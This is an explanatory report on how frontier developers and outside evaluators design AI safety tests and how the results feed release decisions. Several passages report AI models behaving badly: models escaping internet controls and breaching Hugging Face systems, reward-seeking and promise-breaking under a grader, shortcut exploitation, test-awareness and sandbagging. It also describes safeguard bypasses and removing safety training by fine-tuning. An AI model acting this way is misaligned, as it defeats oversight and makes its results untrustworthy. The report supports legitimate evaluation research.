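# Industry involvement in designing AI safety evaluations and its influence on release decisions

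## What is a safety evaluation, and how does it enter a release decision?

A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model can or would cause serious harm, or whether the safeguards around it work. Developers, the companies that train and release AI models (such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), run these tests before a release and often bring in outsiders. Some outside researchers design tests with the developer's engineers, some work in its offices, and some test a model without the developer's help. The results go to the people who make the release decision, which is the developer's choice to release, delay, restrict or withhold the model, or to add safeguards. There is little direct evidence on how much outside work affects that decision, or on whether it has more effect when the developer helped build the test.

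In 2023, developers began writing down how test results should affect releases. The research nonprofit METR proposed what has become the usual form, a safety framework, which is a published policy on which risks a developer tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. Anthropic adopted one that September, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to do the same. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The policies cover frontier models, which are among the most capable models at the time. Nine of the twelve policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer promises stronger protections, and nine state conditions for halting a planned release.

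### One evaluation, step by step

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model could help a beginner make a biological weapon. Its staff first write a threat model, which describes a plausible path from the model's abilities to a catastrophe, and derive a threshold from it. In OpenAI's wording, which METR reproduces, a model reaches the "High" level for biology if it gives meaningful help to a person with basic technical training in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. A model that only repeats what a patient reader could have found in 2021 therefore stays below the threshold, even if its answers look alarming.

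Nobody can test that threshold directly, because that would mean trying to make a weapon. The task writers, often company staff working with biologists, use indirect tests instead. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, Anthropic used several, including trials of how much the model helped novices, a test of whether it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions. Each test covers part of the threshold, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

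The next step is elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. A released model refuses many dangerous requests, so testers who want to measure ability prefer a helpful-only model, a version trained to answer every request. They may also give it tools, more computing time, and software that lets it work through many steps. Elicitation needs care because, as Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) explains, other people may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than the company puts into assessing the risk. A low score from a poorly elicited model gives false reassurance. But METR found a commitment to full elicitation in only seven of the twelve frameworks.

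Testers then run the evaluation on a particular checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training. The choice of checkpoint matters because the released version may be stronger than the one tested. Google fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. For later versions, its staff first check whether the model's abilities have grown enough to undermine the reasoning in the earlier assessment, and repeat the full assessment only if they have. Some tests need only an answer key for scoring, while others need experts to grade long answers and compare them with what human specialists write.

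Interpreting the results takes more judgement than any other step. The score is a number, but the threshold is usually a written description of how a model could help people cause harm, for example with weapons, so somebody has to decide whether the score meets it. Google sets an "alert threshold" that is meant to be triggered before a model reaches the dangerous level, and its staff may base it on expert opinion as well as test results. The company acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Some developers, including xAI and Magic, rely more on fixed numerical benchmarks. Where interpretation depends heavily on judgement, an outside evaluator and a developer can disagree about the risk from the same scores without either having made an error.

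### Who decides

In an in-house evaluation, the developer's staff carry out every step. Outsiders can take over almost any of these steps, including writing the tasks, running the test, scoring the results and arguing about what the scores mean. But under the frameworks of the three largest American developers, the company makes the final decision on release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, names two people who make the "ultimate determination". Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice. Google's framework refers only to the "appropriate governance function", though Google (2026) elsewhere names a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind as the body that approves model releases.

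| Developer | Who prepares the case | Who decides | Who stands above them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In-house experts, who draft a Risk Report | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, who receive the report after approval |
| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | The board's Safety and Security Committee |
| Google DeepMind | Staff, with inside and outside experts "as needed" | The Launch Review forum | Google's internal legal, compliance and safety reviews |

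The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and help choose its board members. Anthropic must get approval from both the trust and the board only when its case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that its models add little to the risk that competitors already create.

Test results now bind Anthropic's release decisions less firmly than they once did. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research centre GovAI, recounts that the company's first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and explains in each Risk Report whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Anthropic argues that a developer who pauses alone lets those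 with the weakest protections set the pace. It still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor is close. Google likewise allows its reviewers to consider whether rival models with the same abilities are already public and less protected. Under rules like these, a decider can accept an evaluator's finding in full and still release the model, so influence on the decision is harder to trace than it would be if a given result automatically triggered a pause.

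### Whose evaluation is it?

Auditors have terms for who conducts an evaluation. In a first-party evaluation, the developer tests its own model. In a second-party evaluation, the tester is outside the company but works for it or with it, as a contractor does. In a third-party evaluation, the tester has no such tie.

The AI industry uses "third-party" much more loosely, for nearly any outsider. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a body that the large developers founded, describes "third-party assessments" as a complement to internal safety work, not a replacement, because staff know their systems deeply while outsiders bring specialised expertise and their own method. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a programme of embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work within the company with access to internal systems, staff and documents. Journalists called this a third-party programme too.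 Yet according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), one of the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom the company has not approved in advance, so a traditional auditor would probably call this second-party work.

It is more useful to take independence apart. It has at least four components, and an evaluator can have some without the others:

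- Design: who settles the risk, the tasks, the method and the scoring.
- Access: what the evaluator can see, and who can take that access away.
- Funding: who pays, and how badly the evaluator needs the developer's continued goodwill.
- Publication: who controls what the public gets to read.

A university group that buys ordinary access to a released model, writes its own tests and posts the results is independent in design, funding and publication. But it has only the access any customer has, and gets it only after the release decision. METR, by contrast, had a staff member spend three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and reports finding several new vulnerabilities. That work was possible only because Anthropic gave the staff member access that customers don't have.

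Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers of its Risk Reports are a third combination, with strong independence in funding and publication but weak independence in test design. A reviewing organisation must not hold a financial interest in Anthropic, and should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its revenue and reputation. It may publish criticism freely as long as it leaves out confidential information. But it receives a report that Anthropic's staff wrote about tests that Anthropic largely chose. This is a methodology review, in which outsiders examine the developer's tests and reasoning without rerunning the tests.

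In a jointly designed evaluation, outside researchers and the developer's staff decide together on the risk to test, the tasks, the method or the scoring. In an independent evaluation, people outside the developer decide the design and the conclusions, even if they depend on the developer for money or access to the model.

Five organisations do much of the outside evaluation work. METR, based in Berkeley, California, measures how much AI systems can do on their own and reviews developers' risk reports. Apollo Research, founded in London, tests whether models deceive people or pursue hidden aims. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, builds tools for examining how models behave and why. The UK AI Security Institute, a British government body, tests frontier models. Its nearest American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), within the US Department of Commerce. OpenAI's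 *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists METR, Apollo Research and Transluce as participants in its embedded programme, along with Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

### "As appropriate"

The frameworks define thresholds precisely but are much vaguer about the role of external parties. Anthropic promises to report evaluations by its own staff "and by external parties as appropriate". Google involves external parties "where required or appropriate" and "may engage" outside actors, including governments. Each developer judges what is appropriate, except where a law requires more. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework, which covers "external expert input", to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union.

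Anthropic comes closest to a firm duty. It must obtain a full external review when a Risk Report both covers a model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research and omits so much from its public version that a reader could not judge the conclusions. Anthropic's own executives, board or trust decide whether the second condition is met. Since April 2026, the trust can also request a review on its own initiative and must approve the choice of reviewer, according to Anthropic's list of changes.

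The timetable limits how much an outside review can affect a release. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not with each model. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report first. It then goes to the board and trust, and within a week of that to the outside reviewers, who have 30 days to comment publicly. Anthropic writes that it would like the outside review to come before the board's, and may require this later. For now, a reviewer who finds a serious flaw will often be commenting on a model already in use, though the finding could still change safeguards or the next release decision.

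### OpenAI's staged review

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, gives a more recent description of a decision chain. That July, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI models had got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broken into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then tightened its requirements for training, testing and release.

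OpenAI moves a model through three stages: research, use by employees, and release to outside users. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. A Japanese article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes what the reviewers look at. Before employees get the model for everyday work, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and how easily monitors can follow what it is doing. Some of these tests look for a particular failure, such as bypassing a security restriction. Others replay records of real work in Codex, the company's coding tool, to see how the model tends to behave. Before public release, OpenAI runs further safety evaluations and automated attacks on the safeguards, and reviews the alerts that the model set off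 while employees were using it. Outside parties also test the most capable models at this point. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at any stage, and the board's safety committee oversees them.

So outside testing happens mainly at the final decision point, after the model has already had access to the company's code and internal messages. The embedded assessors are a partial exception, since NPR reports that they will see some internal models and training processes.

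OpenAI wants the evidence at these gates presented as a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as for aircraft. The Preparedness Framework behind the chain is also changing. OpenAI called it the foundation of its approach in May, and by August was describing the original version, written largely in 2023, as obsolete for models that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models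 Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*.

### What counts as influence

Outsiders cannot watch a release meeting. They can watch what the developer does afterwards, and an evaluation may lead to any of five observable outcomes:

1. The developer stops or delays the release.
2. It changes the safeguards before release.
3. It changes the model's risk rating.
4. It changes the model, its safeguards or its availability after release.
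5. It cites the result, for example in the system card (the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards), and makes no visible change.

A claim of influence is weakest for the fifth outcome, which is listed because a citation can easily be mistaken for an effect. The other outcomes can occur together. In September 2026, after further evaluations of its Astra model, OpenAI concluded that the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives the model a "Critical" cyber rating, the company's first. Under the framework, that rating required stronger safeguards, so the third outcome led to the second.

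Attributing a release decision to a particular evaluation is harder than classifying the decision. OpenAI also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because, according to EconoTimes, it needed more time to meet its safety standards. That is a delay on safety grounds, but the reported reason does not link it to any particular evaluation, let alone an outside one. The best public evidence of an evaluation's influence is a documented response, meaning a specific change that the developer publicly attributes to a finding. Counting documented responses will miss some influence, because an engineer who expects a hard test may fix the problem beforehand, and a finding may change minds in a private call. It can also credit an evaluator with a change that the developer had already planned.

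## How do outside researchers and company engineers design an evaluation together?

A company's engineers have the model and know how they trained it. They can give outside researchers pre-release checkpoints, helpful-only versions, and enough computing power to retrain a model and test it again. They can also share the model's reasoning traces, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. These traces matter most in tests for sandbagging, where a model notices the test and does badly on purpose, because researchers can't tell sandbagging from a real inability to do the task by looking at the answers alone.

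Outside researchers bring knowledge that software companies rarely have. For its tests on biological threats, OpenAI wrote the questions and the grading guide with Gryphon Scientific, a firm that had worked with dangerous biological agents in national security. OpenAI's staff then had an older model grade the answers, compared its grades with a biosecurity expert's, and adjusted the guide after the expert's comments. Outside researchers may also bring their own threat model, and they have some independence from the company, since staff at METR and Apollo Research don't have to defend a launch date.

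Outsiders who test a closed model normally get some help from its developer. METR lists 15 reports on model evaluations since March 2023 and marks 12 of them as partnerships. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models from China, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. But a partnership may involve little more than access and free use of the model, so the label doesn't show who designed the tests.

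### How much the company shapes the test

In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI sorts its work with outsiders into three forms, which differ greatly in how much of the evaluation the outsiders design.

| Form | Who sets the question | Who sets the method | Who draws the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation | OpenAI coordinates the risk areas, and the outside team frames its own claim | The outside team | The outside team, with OpenAI's review before publication |
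| Methodology review | OpenAI | OpenAI, after hearing the reviewers' recommendations | OpenAI |
| Expert probing | OpenAI | The experts invent scenarios, and OpenAI supplies the survey | The experts score the model's help, and OpenAI decides what the scores mean for the release |

Outside teams ran independent evaluations of GPT-5, covering areas such as deception, offensive hacking and long stretches of unsupervised work. OpenAI gave them early checkpoints and a selection of its own results, and some teams also got reasoning traces or versions with fewer safeguards. The teams used their own methods. METR, for instance, estimated the model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they would take a person.

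Outside experts have a narrower role in the design when a company asks them to probe a model. OpenAI asked a panel of specialists to devise biological scenarios, work through them with a helpful-only model, and score how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. But OpenAI had already chosen the question, which was whether the model would bring a motivated novice materially closer to success.

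Outside researchers and company engineers tend to share decisions about particular parts of a test, and none of the three involves designing a whole test together. For example, when the UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on GPT-5.5, OpenAI supplied the malicious hacking requests and the institute's specialists designed the attack. The specialists found a single pattern that got past the safeguards on every request.

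That case comes from OpenAI's advice to outside testers, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026). Much of the advice concerns the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, tracks its progress and retries failed steps. It advises testers to first state which claim they want to support: that a model can do something, that its safeguards hold against an attack, or that it outperforms another model. To find the most a model can do, they need the strongest harness a capable user would reasonably use. To compare two models, they need to keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. In one of the institute's hacking tests, raising only the budget, from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million.

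The playbook also covers ways a score can mislead. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 after human reviewers threw out successes that the model got by exploiting shortcuts. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that high scores might block its release, and the model still answered correctly. In 52% of the samples, however, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the reasoning traces that the model suspected an alignment test, which makes its correct answers less reassuring.

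OpenAI now sends outside testers guidance on elicitation and asks those who measure capability to run at least a baseline through Codex. This gives the company some influence over tests that it calls independent. In capability tests, though, its advice will mostly raise scores, which makes a stricter risk rating more likely, so the advice seems unlikely to be a way of hiding danger. High scores also help sell models. OpenAI leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment, a model's tendency to act against its developers' intentions. The choice of set-up is more contentious in those tests because it can change how the model behaves as well as how much it can do.

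### Reviewing a test too large to repeat

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model with downloadable weights. OpenAI cannot take the weights back, and anyone who has them can train away the model's refusals, so testing only the model as shipped would have missed the main danger. OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious actor could retrain the model to reach the "High" level in biology or cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework.

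In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained a model as an attacker might, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI's engineers rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it stopped refusing. They then trained one version on tasks related to biological threats, with web browsing and data from human experts, and another on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver exploits flaws in a computer system to find a hidden string. Finally, they compared these versions with other models.

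Few organisations outside the large developers have the equipment or skills to repeat this procedure, so OpenAI asked three outside parties to criticise it: METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio, and the researcher Daniel Kang. They received a draft of the paper, details of the training data, and transcripts from an earlier trial of the procedure on another model, o4-mini. They also had an hour to question the authors. The exchange took several weeks.

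OpenAI set narrow terms. According to METR (2025), a recommendation was in scope only if it concerned catastrophic risk, dealt with elicitation or additional tests, and could be carried out within 14 business days with data OpenAI could get. An earlier version of the guidelines had also allowed recommendations on safeguards. METR was not asked, and did not try, to judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

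The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had labelled urgent. METR alone accounts for 17 of the 22. OpenAI counts nine of those as adopted, while METR's own table adds up to eight. (The counts of urgent items do not fit together either: METR marked six of its own as urgent, which leaves six for the other two reviewers, who seem to have made only five recommendations between them.)

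The most useful changes concerned ProtocolQA, a test in which the model must explain how to fix an error planted in a published laboratory procedure. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the expert baseline on every biology test but ProtocolQA, out of four, so a flaw in this test could decide whether a model counted as High. An earlier version had overestimated how well models did, so OpenAI corrected it and ran all the models again. OpenAI also added practice at finding planted errors to the malicious training, and built a new test from 52 laboratory procedures that are not available online. Every model scored below the median expert's 42% on ProtocolQA and below the 36.4% threshold on the new test.

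OpenAI turned down three urgent recommendations and published its reasons:

- One reviewer wanted every test run with a harness that makes many attempts and keeps the best. OpenAI replied that it had done some of this elsewhere and expected little from full reruns.
- Another proposal was to drop ProtocolQA from the risk thresholds because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, since no other test gave the same signal, and added that wider changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release.
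- The third asked how far an open model could fill the gaps left by a closed model's refusals. OpenAI's past tests had shown that closed models hardly ever refused the harmless stand-in tasks, so it expected to learn little.

METR also did not get what it considered clear criteria for a High rating. OpenAI first told METR that it judges by a "holistic process", and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not disclose them. So the reviewers could improve the measurement but not check the threshold that OpenAI compared it with.

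METR's recommendations went to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group as well as to the researchers, and the group concluded that even the maliciously trained versions did not reach the High capability level. This is good evidence that outside review changed a test before a release, but there is no public sign that it changed the release itself. OpenAI's further argument for going ahead rested partly on an outside test. SecureBio found that the retrained model generally did better on biological tasks than DeepSeek R1, the most capable open model available to it for comparison at the time. Two newer Chinese models appeared during the work. OpenAI found in its own follow-up that they were competitive with gpt-oss, and therefore concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could already do.

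### Joint research on unreleased checkpoints

Outside researchers and company engineers have collaborated most closely in research. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) examines whether training teaches a model to seek high scores from the automated process that grades its work, at the expense of what users and developers want. Six of the eight authors worked at Apollo Research and two at OpenAI.

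Behaviour alone does not normally answer the question, because a model that wants to please the grader and a model that wants to do as its developers intend will act identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing. The team separated the two by changing what the model believed. They had a language model write about 4,600 documents (memos, news articles, papers) from an imaginary world in which the grader prefers, say, double quotation marks in code, and as many again in which users prefer single ones. They trained one copy of the model on this collection and a second copy on its mirror image, then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. For any feature of the code, the measure is

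*grader gap = (rate of the feature when the grader wants it and users want the opposite) − (rate of the feature when users want it and the grader wants the opposite).*

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader rather than the other authority. The researchers had first tried documents about a single authority, but couldn't tell from the results whom the model was following. A model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law preferred a certain style, reasoned that the leadership must endorse the law, and adopted the style. The researchers could tell only when two authorities directly conflicted.

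They applied the method to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that was aimed at capability and included no safety training. Each checkpoint needed 36 retrained copies, one for each combination of three style features, six pairs of authorities and two directions. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on, whichever authority the grader was paired with. The gap changed comparatively little for pairs that did not include the grader.

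Quotation marks are harmless, so the team next tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, but it can't complete the work without that tool. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finished work, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

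To check the method, the researchers also ran it on models whose aims they knew. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified three models that they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On three other sets of tasks, however, it wrongly showed the user-pleasing model leaning slightly towards the grader. They then tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety group, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. For one of these, a version of gpt-oss-120b, the average gap on one feature was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The main weakness is that the trend over training comes from a single run of one model. The team also had to adjust the method many times before it worked, so a gap of zero in a new model might only mean that the method was poorly set up.

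According to the list of contributions, Apollo's Alexander Meinke proposed the research and Axel Højmark ran the main experiments, while Jenny Nitishinskaya led OpenAI's side and did most of the training and the supporting infrastructure work. Apollo could have studied gpt-oss-120b without OpenAI, since the model's weights are public, but only OpenAI had the intermediate checkpoints needed to show that the tendency grows during o3's training.

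The partners had worked together before, on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), which studied how to train models not to scheme, or covertly pursue hidden aims. The training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders. The researchers also saw many cases of models reasoning openly about how to get a high score on coding tests, which is one reason the later study began with code. The later study also reused two of the earlier checkpoints and a test that pressures the model to falsify regulatory reports.

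OpenAI published the 2026 results on its own research blog even though they are unflattering to the company, so a partnership can evidently produce bad news. The post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), adds that the collaboration is continuing. The results put no launch at risk, however, because they concerned checkpoints that had never been through safety training and appeared in July 2026, more than a year after METR had published its evaluation of the finished o3.

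### Criticising the company's own argument

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports start later, after the company has run its tests and written up what it thinks they show. The first came out in October 2025, alongside *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) and an internal review. Sabotage here means autonomous actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

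METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes the next review, which covered Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic shared an unredacted draft on 11 February, and METR asked for clarification on more than two dozen points, mostly in a shared chat channel and document comments. METR sent a draft review on 25 February. Anthropic had revised its report by 3 March, and METR then withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones.

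METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but it thought the model might have recognised some of the alignment tests as tests, and that a small staff survey was weak evidence about what the model could do. Anthropic privately told METR that an experiment on hidden side tasks had methodological problems and that the model had probably done worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained errors nobody had caught.

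METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) focuses mainly on the staff survey. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so even if all 16 had chosen it, they could have believed the chance was 40%. Five people gave a higher answer at first. Anthropic's staff contacted them, and the company then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report. For future surveys, it recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an option for a chance below 1%.

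METR finished the first of the two 2026 reviews weeks after Opus 4.6 was released to the public and the second months after, so neither could have affected the release. Outside review has not become routine either. thezvi (2026), a commentator on AI, noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review for Anthropic's August 2026 report but had not.

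### Competitors as outside testers

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tried another arrangement, in which each ran in-house safety tests on the other's public models. They agreed to the exercise together and called it a joint evaluation, but each company chose its own tests, accessed the other's models much as a customer would, and published its own findings. The only special accommodation was that each relaxed some of the outer safeguards that would have interrupted the other's tests.

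OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude models were very good at keeping to their operator's instructions when a user tried to override them. They were weaker than OpenAI's reasoning models at resisting jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's safety training. In tests of factual accuracy, Claude declined to answer up to 70% of the time. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for flattery, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, among other things, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. VentureBeat reported that the older chat model GPT-4.1 was susceptible to misuse.

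The scores are a poor basis for ranking the companies. OpenAI's testers developed one set of attacks by looking for weak points in OpenAI's own models, then replayed those conversations to Claude, which may have other weak points that nobody looked for. On one jailbreak test, Claude seemed to do worse than o3 until OpenAI accounted for the automated grader's mistakes. The exercise also offers little evidence of an effect on a release, because OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings mostly matched its existing research priorities, and it had already launched GPT-5 by the time the results came out.

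### What joint design gains and what it risks

The best argument for designing tests together is that outsiders who work alone can easily get the measurement wrong. They may use a weak harness, mistake a refusal for an inability, or never see reasoning that would change how they interpret a good score. The gpt-oss review supports this argument. METR knew which biology test mattered most, OpenAI could retrain the model and rerun everything, and the final test was better than the draft. The review also reached OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group before the release, which would be impossible for an evaluator who has to wait for a public model.

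Supporters add that engineers are more likely to trust and use a test they helped build. This is plausible, but the cases here don't establish it. OpenAI's engineers took part in the gpt-oss exchange from the beginning and still declined half the recommendations. Anthropic revised a report in response to critics who had designed none of its tests. In both cases, the engineers acted on specific criticism that they could address in a few weeks, and that kind of criticism doesn't require joint design.

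The most serious objection is that the company frames the question, and good work on a badly framed question can mislead more than no work. OpenAI defined the attacker in the gpt-oss study as someone with limited resources. METR points out that its reviewers therefore did not consider, for example, a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own purposes and then publishes the result. Defenders of joint work can answer that METR disclosed this publicly, and that readers can account for a study's limits once they know them. That answer is fair if reviewers can see the limits and their contracts let them report those limits. It is less convincing for OpenAI's undisclosed thresholds, which METR knew about but could not examine.

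A second worry is that long-standing partners come to share blind spots. Nobody has measured this, but the exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI hints at it. Anthropic's tests included scenarios on whistleblowing, spirituality and bizarre behaviour, which OpenAI acknowledged went beyond the areas it prioritises in its own testing. A group that had spent years refining OpenAI's tests with its staff might not have thought of them. One partial remedy is to check a method on models that others trained independently, as Apollo and OpenAI did with Redwood Research's models in the reward-seeking study.

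In its review of the automated R&D section of Anthropic's report, METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's original report alone. It relied instead on its own evaluations of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that anyone had used the model to automate a dangerous field of research.

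## What can evaluators learn without working with the company's engineers?

Evaluators who design their tests without a company's engineers use the model through its public interface, download its weights if the developer has published them, or receive the model before release and test it as they see fit. In each case, a model's success on a test is easier to interpret than its failure. A model that breaks into a well-protected server during a test has that ability, but one that fails might have succeeded with a more skilled tester.

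In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol the same hacking challenges on real software and hardware. Astra's success rate was 63% on the easy challenges and 39% on the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category. These results are good evidence that Astra is the better hacker, but they don't show whether either model could solve the top challenges with different tools or a larger budget.

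### Through the public interface

The easiest method is to open an account, send the model prompts and score the answers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists many flaws that outsiders found in released models. Some researchers got past safeguards by writing in languages that are scarce in training data. Others used the companies' retraining services to remove a model's safety training, by methods the platforms could not detect. Developers can't easily dismiss such findings, because any customer could do the same.

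A harmless answer is much weaker evidence than a harmful one. Longpre and colleagues point out that the tester often can't tell whether a filter caught the question, the model declined, or the interface cut off the reply. If a filter blocked the question, the model may still be able to help anyone who gets around the filter.

Limits on the number of requests can also keep evaluators from finding rare failures. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts. A tester who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance (0.999^100) of never seeing it. To have a 95% chance of seeing it once, the tester would need about 3,000 attempts. Millions of users will make that many attempts quickly, but a researcher with an ordinary account may not.

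### With downloadable weights

A tester who has the weights can run the model without the company's filters, as often as the hardware allows. The tester can also retrain it to stop refusing and examine its activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it works. The company can't close the tester's account or quietly replace the model with a newer version, so other researchers can repeat the test on the same system. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that this depth of access has proved most useful on open models for finding harmful behaviour and possible sandbagging.

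Even so, a weak result doesn't show that the model is safe, because retraining is a form of elicitation, and testers can do it badly or run out of computing power. Testers who have the weights still lack the training data, the earlier checkpoints and the developer's own results, and their tests come too late to affect the release.

A company that works with evaluators can tell them whether their findings fit its internal results. For METR's report on GPT-5, OpenAI confirmed that the findings did not contradict the company's own. METR wrote its three reports on Chinese models without company involvement, so it had no such confirmation and couldn't learn whether the developers' staff had got better performance from the models. But OpenAI reviews outside teams' findings before publication, while the Chinese developers had no say in what METR wrote. The reports cover different models, so comparing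 their results can't show which arrangement produces more accurate evaluations.

### With an unreleased model but no help

A developer can also supply a model before release and leave the tests to the evaluator. Of the three arrangements, only this one lets the evaluator report findings while the developer is still deciding about the release. If the developer also provides a helpful-only version or switches off the filters, the evaluator can tell whether the model or a filter produced a refusal.

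An evaluator working alone still has to discover, usually within days, which tools and settings best bring out the model's abilities. The company may also keep training the model after the test. A pre-release model's success on a task is therefore good evidence that it had the ability at that point in training, but a failure supports a claim of safety only if the evaluator had time to try hard and the released version is much the same.

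### Three levels of access

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, which they believe match the standards in the code. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the company discloses | Time | Suggested use |
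|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Send prompts and read answers and reasoning traces, using checkpoints and helpful-only versions, with filters on or off | The model's standing instructions, topics left out of training, brief statements about internal tests, how the safeguards work and perform | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Retrain the model on the evaluator's own data, change how it picks words, see the probability of each word and the filters' responses | Detailed descriptions of internal test methods, settings for tools and data access | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in ability |
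| AL3, "white-box" | Read and alter activations, retrain towards any chosen goal, inspect the filters directly | A breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, rules on employees' access | More than 20 business days | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

At AL2, a tester can multiply the word probabilities in a particular dangerous answer to calculate how likely the model is to give it, without waiting for a rare answer to turn up. This works only for answers that the tester thought to check. Retraining can bring out abilities that the model hides or refuses to use. At AL3, a tester can also look for internal signs of deception, which may be present even when the answers look honest.

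One kind of access doesn't fully replace another. Even a tester who has seen all the training data will find it very hard to detect a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour) by asking the model questions. Extra documents are also of little use to a team without time to read them.

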